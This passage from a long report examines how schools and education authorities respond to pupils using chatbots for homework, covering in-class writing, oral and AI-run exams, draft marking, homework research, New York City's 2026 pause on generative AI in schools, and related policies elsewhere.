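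American law requires little of this from a public school. RNH's parents complained that he could not appeal, and Levenson answered that the Constitution did not entitle him to an appeal. An appeal would have made little difference to RNH, who had confessed. But for a pupil who denies using AI, it may be the only chance to have someone new look at the evidence. For that reason, LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* (2026) advises schools to have appeals decided by someone who had no part in the first decision.

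## Teachers who moved writing into the classroom

Because teachers can seldom prove who wrote an essay at home, some have changed the work they set. Al Rabanera teaches maths at La Vista High School in Fullerton, California, to pupils as old as 19 who lack the credits to graduate. He tells each new class that he knows they use AI. According to LA School Report's *The End of Homework?*, he has stopped sending home problems that pupils can paste into a chatbot. They now do design challenges in class, make posters, and work out interest and monthly payments in a unit on buying a car. For practice, he often has them invent word problems about things they like. A chatbot can do this too, so it works best in the classroom.

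Michigan Public's *To keep AI out of her classroom* (2026) describes how Chanea Bond, a high school English teacher in Fort Worth, Texas, collects nearly all assignments handwritten, even though every pupil at the school has a school laptop. Her lessons start with several minutes of writing in a paper journal. Casey Cuny, an English teacher with 23 years' experience, told Fortune (2025) that "anything you send home, you have to assume is being AI'ed".

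Paige Wyatt, the English teacher who bought detection software with her own money, left teaching in 2025, partly because of AI. By then her pupils were using QuillBot to disguise AI-written text. She would consider going back if a school gave her more help catching students who use AI.

### Guidance without much help

Administrators had often talked to Wyatt about planning lessons with AI, but she never got the help she wanted with pupils who copied Google's AI summaries. Kate Conroy, an English teacher in West Philadelphia, told 404 Media she was appalled that she had to complete training that encouraged teachers and pupils to use AI.

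State governments have mostly left the problem to schools. Lily Altavena's September 2026 review for Chalkbeat found that the District of Columbia and at least 37 states had issued recommendations on AI, ranging from short web pages to a 400-page document in Illinois. Many of these documents covered academic integrity in a page or a few paragraphs. More than a third of the states warned schools not to rely solely on AI detectors, but many of those states offered little more than a list of acceptable uses. At least 13 states had passed laws on AI in education, most of which directed state agencies or school districts to write their own guidance.

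Some states give more definite guidance. The American Prospect (2025) reports that West Virginia bans generative AI on assignments unless a pupil has approval, and requires teachers to be clear about when and how pupils may use it. Ohio offers sample agreements between pupils and teachers, while California suggests that teachers and pupils write the rules together. Even under West Virginia's rule, teachers have to find out whether pupils used AI without approval.

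In July 2026, Sara Brescia, a school board member in Manassas, Virginia, proposed adding AI misuse to the student code of conduct, with penalties up to expulsion. Her colleagues voted the proposal down. One worried that it would burden teachers without giving them a way to identify AI-written work. According to *84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026), only about three in ten schools nationally have rules on using AI for homework.

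Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT, told Chalkbeat that there was no evidence-based policy to recommend and that "we're just making stuff up". That is a fair reason for states to keep their guidance vague, since a state that had demanded a firm remedy in 2023 might well have chosen detectors, which half of the ten largest American school districts now explicitly discourage. But states should still help teachers find time, because teachers need it for almost everything they have tried since.

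### Writing by hand in class

When Bond's pupils write by hand in front of her, she can be fairly sure that the sentences are theirs. Their marks therefore remain evidence of how well they write, and they still get practice because they have to find the words themselves. The main drawback is the loss of lesson time. An English class that meets four times a week and spends one lesson a fortnight on an essay gives up an eighth of its teaching time. Marking takes at least as long as before, and longer when the handwriting is bad.

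Timed handwriting also rewards speed. If two pupils have equally good arguments and forty minutes each, one who writes fifteen words a minute can produce 600 words, while one who writes eight a minute will stop at 320, probably before reaching her best point. Critics quoted in Axios' *Blue books make an "out of step" campus comeback* (2026) say that pupils working in a second language and those with disabilities are at a massive disadvantage. A laptop with its internet connection switched off would help a pupil who writes slowly by hand, but not one who needs longer to find the English words. That pupil needs extra time, which is hard to give in a fifty-minute lesson.

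The critics also object that a single timed draft shows a student's rushed thoughts. With forty minutes and no second draft, Lena would probably hand in an essay blaming Jack without rereading the scene with the parachutist. A timed essay also cannot show whether she can find sources, compare them and drop the bad ones.

A teacher can recover some of this by spreading the essay over three or four lessons and keeping the papers in a cupboard between lessons. Pupils could do the reading at home and bring one page of notes. A chatbot may have written the notes, but the Middlebury trial suggests that students can still learn from a chatbot's explanations. Because this takes three or four times as many lessons, a teacher could do it perhaps once a term.

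KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reports a finding by the researcher Vinci-Booher that handwriting improves letter recognition more than typing does, but this is little evidence about teenagers' essays. KQED's case for handwritten exams rests partly on the experience of one lecturer, Coupet, who noticed an immediate difference in test results when he went back to them. Most of his students had never taken one at college, and he had to explain where to write their names. A Straits Times article carried by Magzter reports that sales of exam booklets more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, which shows that teachers like the idea. Nobody seems to have run the year-long classroom trial needed to learn whether pupils write better after a year of writing by hand.

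### Ten minutes of questions

According to the same article, those booklets replaced oral recitation when Harvard introduced them in 1857, and a professor burned some of them in protest. Some teachers now want to go back to questioning pupils aloud. A pupil hands in an essay written at home, and the teacher asks why she chose that argument or what a sentence means. The pupil still has time to research and revise, and the teacher gets some evidence of what the pupil understands.

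An American high-school teacher may have 120 pupils. Spending ten minutes with each takes 20 hours per assignment, and scheduling, absences and recording marks can add a lot more. In an introductory computing course cited in *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026), 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams. The conversations alone would take about 105 hours, but the staff spent about 180. In *What I Learned from Giving 71 Oral Exams in 12 Days* (Faculty Focus), a history lecturer reports allowing half an hour per student. The table applies these rates to 120 pupils.

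| Kind of check | Average minutes per pupil | Hours for 120 pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, conversation only | 10 | 20 |
| Ten minutes, with the computing course's overheads | 17 | 34 |
| Half an hour, conversation only | 30 | 60 |
| Ten minutes with one pupil in four | 2.5 | 5 |

Holding the conversations during lessons would still take four hours for a class of 24, or nearly five fifty-minute lessons. During each conversation, the other 23 pupils would have to work quietly by themselves.

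Most schoolteachers could question pupils about their essays regularly only if they checked one pupil in four each time. If the teacher draws names at random for each essay, about a third of pupils will get through four essays without being questioned. A rota would reach everyone, but pupils who had already been questioned would know they were safe. The teacher could instead draw names at random and question any pupils who had been missed at the end of the year.

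Teachers who have tried oral checks tend to like them. *Interactive orals at scale*, a blog post published by HERDSA, an Australasian society for higher education, describes ten-minute conversations that a University of Queensland team held with 230 trainee teachers about lesson plans the trainees had written. The team needed rooms for three weeks, and both staff and students missed appointments. But the examiners felt they could tell within about two minutes how well a student understood the material. Many students said they had worked harder because they knew the conversation was coming. Some who wrote poor essays showed much more understanding when they talked, while a few strong writers struggled. Several students tried to read from scripts. Some with later appointments rehearsed answers based on what friends had told them, but this did not help much because the questions were about their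 own plans.

These are the examiners' impressions, and an examiner who feels confident after two minutes may still be wrong. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, a study of an introductory programming course, lists examiner bias and extra stress for anxious students as known weaknesses of oral exams. The stress may ease with practice. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites work on courses with hundreds of students in which stress fell after the first exam. The paper also notes that examiners are consistent only if they follow a script, which makes it harder to pursue an interesting answer.

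A bad answer is also weak proof of cheating. Sarne and colleagues cite a study from before ChatGPT in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automatic tests had trouble explaining their own code. A teacher who gives marks for the explanation doesn't have to decide whether such a pupil cheated. She can also ask for something new. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) reports that a workshop of computing teachers discussed having students modify their own homework during the exam. Lena could add a paragraph on Piggy to her essay while her teacher watched.

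### Oral exams run by AI

If teachers don't have time to question students themselves, an AI system could do it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe doing this in a business-school course at New York University, after finding that many students could not explain a single decision in their own polished project reports. A voice program examined 36 students for an average of 22 minutes each in one term, and 37 students for an average of 30 minutes each in the next. Three language models then graded the transcripts for less than a dollar per exam. The voice subscription cost another $99 a month.

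The first round had several problems. In 31 per cent of the turns in which it asked questions, the program asked two or more at once. It also interrupted students with "Are you there?" while they were thinking, and it spoke in a copy of a professor's voice that they found aggressive. In a survey, 83 per cent of respondents said the exam was more stressful than a written one. The figure was 63 per cent in the second group, which took the exam after the program was repaired. At least about two-thirds of each group thought the exam had tested their real understanding, though some international students said the hard part was explaining themselves in English under pressure.

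The three models at first gave the same mark in only 29 per cent of cases. After each was shown the others' reasoning, their marks matched in 74 per cent of cases, and in 86 per cent the following term. This agreement does not show that the marks were correct. The course instructor marked the first group's exams separately and more leniently, then conceded most points after seeing the evidence the models had quoted. Ipeirotis and Rizakos say the instructor had been lenient partly from knowing that the course had taught some topics in too little depth. They call the comparison an informal check, and it does not show whose marks were more accurate.

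Sarne and colleagues ran a larger test in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Students could use AI to write their programs. They then had 16 minutes, in a room with a camera, to type answers to three questions from an AI examiner about particular lines of their code. The system examined 247 students over three exercises, at an average cost of no more than $1.37 per sitting.

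On the last exercise, students' exam scores had a correlation of 0.42 with their average grades in the rest of their degree, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for their code quality scores was only 0.05. On the two earlier exercises, the typical program scored 100 out of 100 in the automatic tests. The exam questions were therefore more useful for identifying strong students than the finished programs, which gave almost no indication. Part of the exam correlation may come from general skill at writing explanations, which would raise grades in other courses too.

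The researchers did not compare the AI's marks with those of human examiners. All five appeals against the exam mark succeeded. The system's code reviewer also took marks off 148 of 216 submissions because of a fault in a file that staff had supplied. A school using such a system would need a teacher to hear appeals and a supervised room to stop pupils from using a second chatbot to answer the first. Examining 120 pupils for 16 minutes each would take at least 32 hours on one computer. The study tested university students, and a nervous thirteen-year-old might not show a machine what she knows.

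### Marks for drafts and notes

Some teachers mark the outline, notes and early drafts as well as the finished essay. This mainly protects pupils' writing practice, because they get comments while they can still change their arguments. But for 120 pupils, spending five minutes on each outline and five on each first draft takes 20 hours, as long as a ten-minute conversation with each pupil.

Rachael Zeleny, who directs the writing programme at the University of Baltimore, first told her instructors to use Brisk, an app that replays how a student wrote a document. She admitted to Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post that this was surveillance and a "Band-Aid". Instructors are now starting to ask for a handwritten outline, a video in which students reflect on the work, and transcripts of their chatbot conversations (Tiku, 2026, *These teachers fight AI cheating*). In one exercise, students argue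 about banning books at an imaginary school board meeting against chatbots with names like the Confrontational Parent, and their instructor can read both sides of the exchange.

Pupils can fabricate most of this evidence. Companies sell "humanizers" that they say can fool revision trackers by typing AI-written text slowly into a document. A pupil can also ask a chatbot for an outline, a clumsy first draft and a list of the changes she supposedly made, then copy the outline out by hand. Even a transcript may leave out a second chatbot that told her what to type into the first. Drafts are therefore good evidence for a grade only if pupils write them in class, which takes lesson time in addition to the teacher's marking time. Support for marking drafts comes from teachers' testimony, and there seem to be no trials showing that it reduces outsourcing or improves later writing.

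Marking drafts can also penalise pupils who work without them. A pupil who thinks for a week and then writes the essay in one sitting may invent a draft to get the marks.

### Letting pupils declare their use

The Laguna Beach school district in California worked with Stanford researchers and concluded that its AI rules had created a culture of suspicion. Teachers spent their energy trying to catch cheaters, and pupils felt guilty about using AI at all. The district developed AI Trust You, a Google Docs add-on in which pupils state how much AI they used on an assignment and for what. According to LA School Report, surveys suggest that pupils generally fill it in honestly.

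That evidence is weak, because a pupil who lies on the form may also lie in the survey, like the undergraduates who denied AI use that researchers had observed. Honesty probably also depends on whether declaring AI use lowers the mark. If it does, truthful pupils lose out to those who say nothing. If it never does, a pupil can declare that a chatbot wrote everything and still get full marks.

Declarations of AI use suit practice work better than graded work. They take hardly any marking time and can make a teacher's comments more useful. If a pupil declares that a chatbot rewrote her draft, her teacher can comment on the argument, which is hers, and ask to see the original before commenting on her style. But the teacher can't be sure that the pupil practised the parts the chatbot did.

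A teacher named Kannan, also interviewed by LA School Report, suspected that a pupil was using AI for most of his schoolwork. Instead of reporting him, Kannan had him put his writing back into the chatbot and ask where the writing was weak. Kannan now sometimes does this with whole classes after they have drafted work with AI. The exercise could teach pupils to judge a text, as long as they make some of the criticisms themselves instead of leaving them all to the chatbot.

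### Whether homework is worth keeping

The simplest response is to set less homework. *Are Schools Assigning Less Homework?* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports a survey of 279 American teachers, in which 40 per cent had cut back over the previous two years, 3 per cent had set more and 24 per cent set none. Of those who had cut back, 47 per cent said pupils refused to do homework, while only 29 per cent said technology such as AI had made it less valuable. That 29 per cent is some 32 teachers, or about 12 per cent of all those surveyed.

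Many teachers had doubts about homework anyway. In a survey of teachers in England by Teacher Tapp (2024), 63 per cent would have set less if their school had no policy, and 27 per cent would have set none. Maths teachers were the most likely to want to keep the same amount (44 per cent) and English teachers the least (14 per cent). Jordan (2026) writes in *The end of homework, new GCSEs, and Ofsted judged* that the British movement to abolish homework blames it for teachers' workload, unhealthy working habits and pupils' absence from school.

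Research suggests that older pupils have more to lose if schools drop homework. *Does Homework Improve Academic Achievement?* (Cooper, Robinson and Patall, 2006) summarises an earlier review of 20 studies that compared classes with and without homework. The average high-school student with homework did better than 69 per cent of those without it, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The gap was half as large in junior high school, and there was none in elementary school. A 2017 analysis described in Edutopia's *The Pros and Cons of Homework* found a small benefit even in grades 1 to 4 (an effect size of 0.21) and a larger one in grades 5 to 8 (about 0.41). The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that reviews teaching research, puts the average benefit at five months' extra progress in secondary schools and three in primary schools.

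The pattern has exceptions. *Homework and students' achievement in math and science*, which covers thirty years of research, found a small positive link overall but a comparatively strong one among elementary pupils. Cooper and colleagues also warn that every study in their review had design flaws. Most of this evidence predates ChatGPT, when pupils who handed in homework had more often done it themselves. If half of a class now pastes in the answers, the average benefit should be smaller, though pupils who still do the work may gain as much as before.

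Cooper's earlier review also compared homework with supervised study in school, which is close to what Rabanera and Bond are doing. Homework's advantage over supervised study was only about half its advantage over no homework, and in elementary school supervised study was better. The studies that assigned pupils at random showed no difference between the two. Moving practice into school therefore need not harm learning if the school makes time for it. If a teacher drops four half-hour assignments a week without replacing them, students lose two hours of practice.

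Making homework ungraded is a milder change. Pupils can no longer gain marks by pasting in answers, and unreliable scores stay out of the grade. But pupils who work only for marks may stop doing homework. Harris Cooper, a psychologist at Duke University and the first author of the 2006 review, says in *Why Teachers Still Assign Homework* (Cavanagh and Vilcarino, 2026) that homework lets teachers see what pupils have learned and adjust lessons without waiting for a test, when it may be too late. If pupils kept using AI, teachers would lose that information, and the answers would suggest that the class was ready to move on. A short supervised quiz on the same problems the next morning would give pupils a reason to do them, and would take perhaps ten minutes of the lesson.

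Daniel Hand High School in Connecticut keeps reading as homework and saves discussion for class. Its principal, Anthony Salutari, argues that a pupil who reads only an AI summary will still have to analyse it and take a position in front of others. That is true, but a pupil can form an opinion about Ralph from a summary of *Lord of the Flies* without reading the novel.

Reich makes the broadest case for keeping homework. He accepts that some assignments are useless, but thinks that among the millions of minutes pupils spend on homework "some of it's got to be useful", and that they will learn less without it. The loss may fall mostly on poorer pupils. *6 Things to Know About Homework's Role in Schools Today* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that 28 per cent of teachers in higher-poverty districts set no homework, compared with 17 per cent in better-off ones. Poorer pupils are also more likely to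 have jobs, younger siblings to look after, or parents who cannot help, which is why some teachers consider homework unfair. Janine Bempechat, an education researcher at Boston University, answers that schools should give these pupils time and help to do it during or after school. A supervised homework room would also make it harder for pupils to hand the work to a chatbot, but the school would have to pay someone to run it.

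## New York City's two bans on AI in schools

New York City's school system, the largest in the United States with about 900,000 pupils, has twice tried to keep AI away from its pupils. It blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and reversed that decision in May 2023. In September 2026 it announced a one-year pause on generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or other content on request, for pupils up to the end of eighth grade, when most are thirteen or fourteen. Schools asked for the first ban because they worried about misuse. Parents pressed for the second, many of them objecting to software their children used in class.

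### The block and its reversal

The department blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 after schools requested it, its spokeswoman, Jenna Lyle, said in an email quoted by GovTech. The public learned of the block in early January. In Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, Lyle cited harm to learning and concerns about safety and accuracy, and said that quick answers do not build critical thinking. Pupils and teachers could no longer open the site on the department's devices or networks, though schools could request access to study the technology. Pupils could still use ChatGPT on their own phones and at home, where they do most of the work that teachers feared it would write.

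Adam Stevens, a history teacher at Brooklyn Tech, thought the block was counterproductive. He said schools had trained pupils "to pursue rubric points and not knowledge", and that ChatGPT was a threat only if the points were what mattered. He would have preferred a class to work out how to improve a chatbot's answer to an essay question.

By February the schools chancellor, David Banks, was looking for "guardrails" that would let schools use ChatGPT, according to City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023). He announced the reversal in May in an essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. Banks wrote that the initial caution had been justified but that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for pupils and teachers. He said pupils would need to understand AI in their working lives, and he wanted its benefits shared fairly so that social gaps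 did not widen. He had consulted technology companies and teachers. The essay contains no evidence about learning, and nobody seems to have measured whether the five-month block affected it.

Banks cited a middle school in Queens as an example. Its pupils asked ChatGPT questions and checked the answers, while their teachers experimented with using AI to plan lessons and grade papers. Under the 2026 rules, the school's pupils may not use ChatGPT there, and its teachers may not use AI for grading.

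The city announced an AI Policy Lab in October 2023, as Klein reported in *180 Degree Turn* (2023), but schools waited almost two and a half years for guidance. Some wrote their own rules. Staff at East Side Community School in Manhattan were holding several meetings a week with pupils they suspected of misusing AI, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's Education Dept. is releasing a long-awaited AI policy* (2026).

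### The guidance of March 2026

New York City Public Schools (2026) released its first AI guidance on 24 March and invited comments until 8 May. Kamar Samuels, by then the chancellor, said AI could make teachers more efficient and leave them more time for pupils. The guidance sorted uses by traffic-light colour. Brainstorming lesson plans was green. Translating materials or looking for trends in pupils' data was yellow, meaning a trained person had to check the output. Grading, discipline, counselling and writing special education plans were red.

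Nearly all of this was about what adults do. The department announced that the guidance included policies on academic integrity, but according to Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026), a critical opinion piece, the document listed both "homework and academic integrity" and "cognitive offloading" (leaving one's thinking to a tool) as still under development. Teachers who wanted to know whether a pupil could use a chatbot on an essay at home had to wait for a fuller version, due in June.

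Parents' groups objected to the process as well as the content. The department's own task force wrote the guidance with advice from an outside council that included people from Google, OpenAI and other companies hoping to sell to the city, Chalkbeat reported. Leonie Haimson, who sat on AI working groups the department had set up, had complained in December that the department would not even give her group the names of the AI products in schools, according to Gothamist. Kelly Clancy, founder of Parents for AI Caution, thought the city should show why AI was better for her children than an ordinary classroom before asking how to reduce the harm.

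The campaign grew quickly. In April, a coalition of more than 250 doctors, child development experts and advocacy organisations called for a five-year moratorium in all grades, according to Fortune. In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members signed a letter asking the mayor for a two-year moratorium, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). They cited privacy, critical thinking and a failure to consult parents and teachers. Samuels admitted that the March draft had "missed the mark", according to Tech Policy Press, and the June version never came out.

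Council member Lincoln Restler said parents in his district were angry that their children were talking to AI programs to learn to read. He had received dozens of complaints about it in a year. This helps to explain why the policy that followed deals in detail with classroom software and only briefly with homework.

### The rules for 2026–27

Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Samuels announced the pause on 2 September, eight days before term began. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of those in the system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Mamdani said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", and compared AI to a kitchen stove, which a sixteen-year-old can learn to use but a six-year-old cannot. Samuels said that an eighth-grader learns to find *x* by getting a problem wrong and trying again,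 an argument about effort that recurs throughout the debate.

The school system's policy page, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, sets out the rules by grade. The youngest group starts with 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds.

| Grades | Generative AI used by pupils | Individual screen time in class |
|---|---|---|
| 2-K to 2 | not permitted | none |
| 3 to 5 | not permitted | at most 30 minutes a day recommended |
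| 6 to 8 | not permitted | at most 45 minutes a day recommended |
| 9 to 12 | AI literacy lessons, career courses and five pilots | no limit by grade |

The screen limits exempt tests, remote teaching days and centrally approved instruction such as e-books and coding. Companion chatbots, which offer pupils emotional support or company, are banned in every grade.

Every high-school pupil must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases, data privacy and suitable uses in school. Pupils on career courses may use the AI tools of their trade under a teacher's supervision. Any high school may apply to join one of five pilots, but a pupil can take part in only one. The city has capped the pilots at five classes per school and 50,000 pupils in total, about 17 per cent of those in high school. Pupils outside the pilots and career courses get only the two lessons.

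| Pilot | What pupils do with it | Expected use per pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | get step-by-step maths coaching and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, in class only |
| Brisk Teaching | practise with texts or videos chosen by the teacher | 20 to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | use applications made for an assignment and check AI output for bias | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
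| Intel AI-Ready Schools | develop an AI project on a local problem | one period a week for a semester |

Mamdani told reporters that none of the five was a chatbot. Gould says in Gothamist's *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (2026) that some include chatbots that help with reading, maths and grammar. Both may be partly right, since a coaching program that answers a pupil's messages is a chatbot in one sense but is very different from ChatGPT.

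The policy exempts assistive technology that a disabled pupil receives under a legally binding plan, either an individualised education programme for special education or a "504 plan" for other accommodations. Disabled pupils and those learning English can also keep using other tools they need to follow lessons and communicate. Officials cited a translation app that the department built and eye-tracking software that enables pupils with cerebral palsy to type.

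Teachers may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons and do administrative work, but not to grade, monitor behaviour, or make decisions on placement, promotion or graduation. Only qualified staff may write special education documents or counsel pupils.

### Homework on a private phone

Suppose a seventh-grader in Queens has homework on why the American colonies rebelled. She asks a chatbot on her own phone and hands in its answer. The pause does not cover her phone, so she has broken only the existing rule against passing off someone else's work as her own. Education officials told Gould that misuse of AI carries the same consequences as plagiarism, from a meeting with parents to suspension. To punish her, the school must still show that she used the chatbot, which raises the same difficulties as at Hingham and Adelphi.

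At the mayor and chancellor's press conference (2026), a reporter said that pupils were using AI at home to cheat and asked what tools teachers would get. Samuels replied that the policy would expand teachers' understanding of how to combat AI use outside school, and that conversations with parents mattered. He later spoke of working with schools on clearer "detection mechanisms". The policy page's only specific rule about homework is that pupils must never use Edia for it.

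State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former middle-school maths teacher, recalled at the same event that Photomath could solve photographed problems some years before ChatGPT, and that the department had left teachers to deal with it alone. He welcomed the pause as the guidance he had lacked. However, the policy does not stop pupils from using such apps for their homework at home, as they could then.

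Most of the evidence of harm, including the Chinese exam data and the American maths records, is about pupils who hand their homework to a general chatbot, which the pause does not stop. The pause does remove classroom tutors that hold back the answer, which have done little harm and sometimes a little good in trials. Google's Gemini is an exception, because it comes loaded on many pupils' school laptops and resembles the plain chat tool that lowered exam marks in the Turkish high school. Advocates who met city officials said they had been told that Gemini would be switched off, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). If so, that may be the most useful thing the pause does for learning, at least for pupils who have no other device.

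### Enforcement in the first two months

The city has the most control over what schools buy. Mamdani said it would remove 38 programs or disable their AI features, and his education adviser, Ailish Brady, said that any product whose AI could not be turned off would have to be removed. Principals who want to buy software for less than $25,000 now have to wait for an extra review by the department's technology, legal and contracts staff. But the review process covers privacy and security, and the department is still building the capacity to judge whether students learn from a product. In March, free tools did not have to go through the review process.

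When asked about penalties for pupils or teachers, Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to comply. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, objected that school staff would have to work out "after the fact" whether their software was allowed. He wanted the city to start with the suppliers. Samuels conceded that schools might have more AI tools than the 38, because companies add AI features when they update old products, and said companies must now tell the city when they do this.

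Teachers began the school year without the list of barred tools. Chalkbeat obtained it after more than a month of requests and published it on 23 October in *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). The list included widely used reading and maths curricula, tests and a chatbot the department had developed. Several companies said their products did not use the barred kind of AI and that they did not know why the city had flagged them. A handful had switched off their AI features and received permission to carry on. The department said it was still working out with companies which features they could disable, so six weeks into the school year teachers could not always tell whether a reading program was allowed.

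### Objections and replies

Some critics say the pause will leave pupils badly prepared. Richard Buery, who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, an anti-poverty charity in New York, called a blanket ban through middle school a mistake. He said teachers were already using AI to give pupils faster feedback and to make lessons that parents could use at home. Mamdani replies that high school is early enough. That seems right for learning to operate a chatbot, a skill that pupils pick up quickly and that changes every year. The argument about feedback is stronger, because a twelve-year-old who waits two weeks for comments on a paragraph loses something, and the rule against grading with AI doesn't shorten the wait.

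The objection about inequality is harder to answer. Jean-Claude Brizard, a former New York principal who now heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein, in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use* (2026), that children of middle- and upper-income parents would learn to use AI anyway and "the poor kids in New York City" would suffer. Banks had given much the same reason for ending the first ban. Most pupils can reach a free chatbot on a phone, however, so poorer children are more likely to lack an adult who makes them use it well than to lack access. A school could provide that adult, but under the pause it cannot do so before ninth grade. Whether this widens the gap depends on how children use AI at home, because an early start will not help richer pupils if many of them paste in their homework.

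Parents who wanted a longer ban also criticized the policy. Clancy pointed out that the screen limits after second grade are only recommendations, which schools can easily ignore, and called the pupils in the pilot "guinea pigs for big tech". Her coalition told K-12 Dive that one year was too short for a proper review. Mamdani answered that the city could extend the pause if the results supported it. Keri Rodrigues, who leads the National Parents Union, objected to how the city had made the decision, saying parents had been promised a voice but "got a policy handed to them after the fact".

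Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, told Klein in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) that generative AI is "hard to disentangle" from ordinary software, which raises a technical doubt about any such ban. Canva and PowerPoint use it for layouts, some phones use it to finish sentences, and Google puts an AI summary above its search results. Lee thinks a district that bans generative AI probably means chatbots and tools that write the essay or solve the problem. Clancy called it lazy to argue that because AI is everywhere, nobody should try to ban it. She thinks restrictions push companies to remove the worst features, and there is some evidence for that in the few companies that had switched theirs off by October. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University agrees that districts can turn off the most troublesome features, but she would rather leave such rules to schools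 and communities than impose one on a whole city.

### What one year can show

The city has promised to base its next steps on the results. A Technology in Schools Coalition of pupils, parents, teachers, officials and experts is due to report in April 2027, before the school year ends. It will struggle to find out whether the pause worked, because all the younger grades stopped at the same time and no group of New York pupils carried on for comparison. Officials had also admitted before the pause that they had little hard data on how much schools were using AI, and they declined to release their survey of it.

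The pilots won't be much easier to judge. Schools apply to join, and those that do probably have more enthusiastic teachers than those that don't. A pupil who uses Quill for 15 minutes a week will spend about nine hours on it over a 36-week school year, too little to show what several hours a week with a chatbot would do. But if more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them at random and give pupils at the accepted and rejected schools the same supervised test in June. This randomised trial would add almost no cost, and New York has enough high schools to make it a good one.

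### Los Angeles, Norway and China

Los Angeles went further on the same day. Its school district, the country's second largest, revealed that filtering software was blocking generative AI on district devices for all of its estimated 378,000 pupils, whatever their age. Previously, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after a lesson in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. Senior administrators had made the change on their own authority, and members of the elected school board learned of it at a committee meeting, as Blume reported in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (2026). Parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches to say thank you. The block also works on pupils' own devices while they are signed in to their district accounts, as Dale explains in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, but they can sign out, and the district has no rule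 about what they do then. Only the district's screen-time limits still depend on grade, with no devices before second grade. The AI committee is to recommend a lasting policy by next year.

Norway moved in the same direction in June 2026, with a near-ban on AI for younger pupils. Norwegian schools give no marks before eighth grade, so the case for keeping chatbots away from these pupils has to rest on what they learn rather than on protecting the value of grades.

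In May 2025, China's education ministry issued guidelines that differ by school stage. Primary pupils may not use open-ended text generators on their own, but a teacher may use one with the class. Lower secondary pupils may examine the reasoning in AI output, and upper secondary pupils may use AI for inquiry projects and study how it works. The guidelines also tell pupils not to copy AI output into homework or exams. The county whose records showed such large losses surveyed its pupils only a month later, so those records can't show whether the guidelines work.

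### The evidence for an age limit

Authorities set limits by age partly because such limits are easy to apply. Schools know which grade each pupil is in, and most New York pupils change schools after eighth grade, so the city can allow or forbid a product for a whole building. The old limit of 13 in Los Angeles matches an American law that protects the online data of children under 13, and neither city's boundary comes from research on learning.

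The educational argument is that beginners need to do the basic steps themselves. Research on calculators gives this some support, since the only group that seemed to lose basic skills was in Grade 4. The Chinese data also support it, since younger pupils lost more marks, though the older ones were more closely supervised. A January 2026 Brookings Institution study, as summarised by LAist, concluded that the risks of AI in classrooms currently outweigh the benefits and that it can undermine children's "foundational development". The study relied on interviews with pupils, teachers and administrators in 50 countries, so it is evidence of what they fear and have noticed, but it does not show at what age the risk declines.

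Mamdani said he had yet to see a study, apart from company-sponsored research, showing that AI benefits elementary or middle-school pupils. He is right that nobody has shown a clear benefit for this age group. The two Tennessee trials in middle schools come closest, but the gains were small and may not have come from the AI. There was also no sign in these trials that the kind of tutor they used harms pupils.

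Other findings fit poorly with New York's grade cutoff. The Turkish pupils who lost marks after practising with a chat tool were in grades 9 to 11, just above it. In the American maths records, the signs of outsourcing were strongest in high school, much weaker in middle school and absent in Grade 5. The pause is therefore strictest for the children who seem to outsource least. A defender could answer that this is the right time to act, before the habit forms, and that high-school pupils have more need to learn about AI. That may be right, but it is a guess, because no large trial seems to have given the same tool to pupils above and below such a cutoff.

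Age is also only a rough guide to who is a beginner. A fifteen-year-old in her first month of Spanish needs to build sentences herself as much as a nine-year-old learning to write in English does, and a good eighth-grade programmer may be ready for help that would undermine a seventeen-year-old beginner's learning. A rule based on the argument about beginners would depend on the subject and the student's stage in the course, and only the teacher could apply it. New York lets its high-school teachers make that judgement for a few minutes a week. Estonia, by contrast, has given its older pupils their own AI accounts.

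## Limits on take-home work in New South Wales and England

New York City's pause covers software in classrooms and has little effect on what pupils do at home. Examination authorities have more influence over homework, because they decide which work counts towards a leaving certificate. In September 2026 New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, limited how much of its certificate pupils can earn with work done at home. England had cut most coursework before ChatGPT appeared, and its regulator now plans to change some of what remains.

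### How school marks reach the certificate

Pupils in New South Wales finish school with the Higher School Certificate (HSC). Half of their result comes from final exams and half from tasks that their school sets and marks during Year 12. Some schools mark more generously than others, so the NSW Education Standards Authority (NESA), which runs the certificate, adjusts each school's marks to fit its pupils' exam results. It does not change the school's ranking of its pupils.

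A pupil who has a chatbot write a take-home essay therefore gains mostly by pushing her classmates down the ranking. If she rises from tenth place in her class to sixth, the four pupils she overtakes each drop a place. If the whole class uses chatbots, the class average does not change, and the ranking depends largely on the other tasks.

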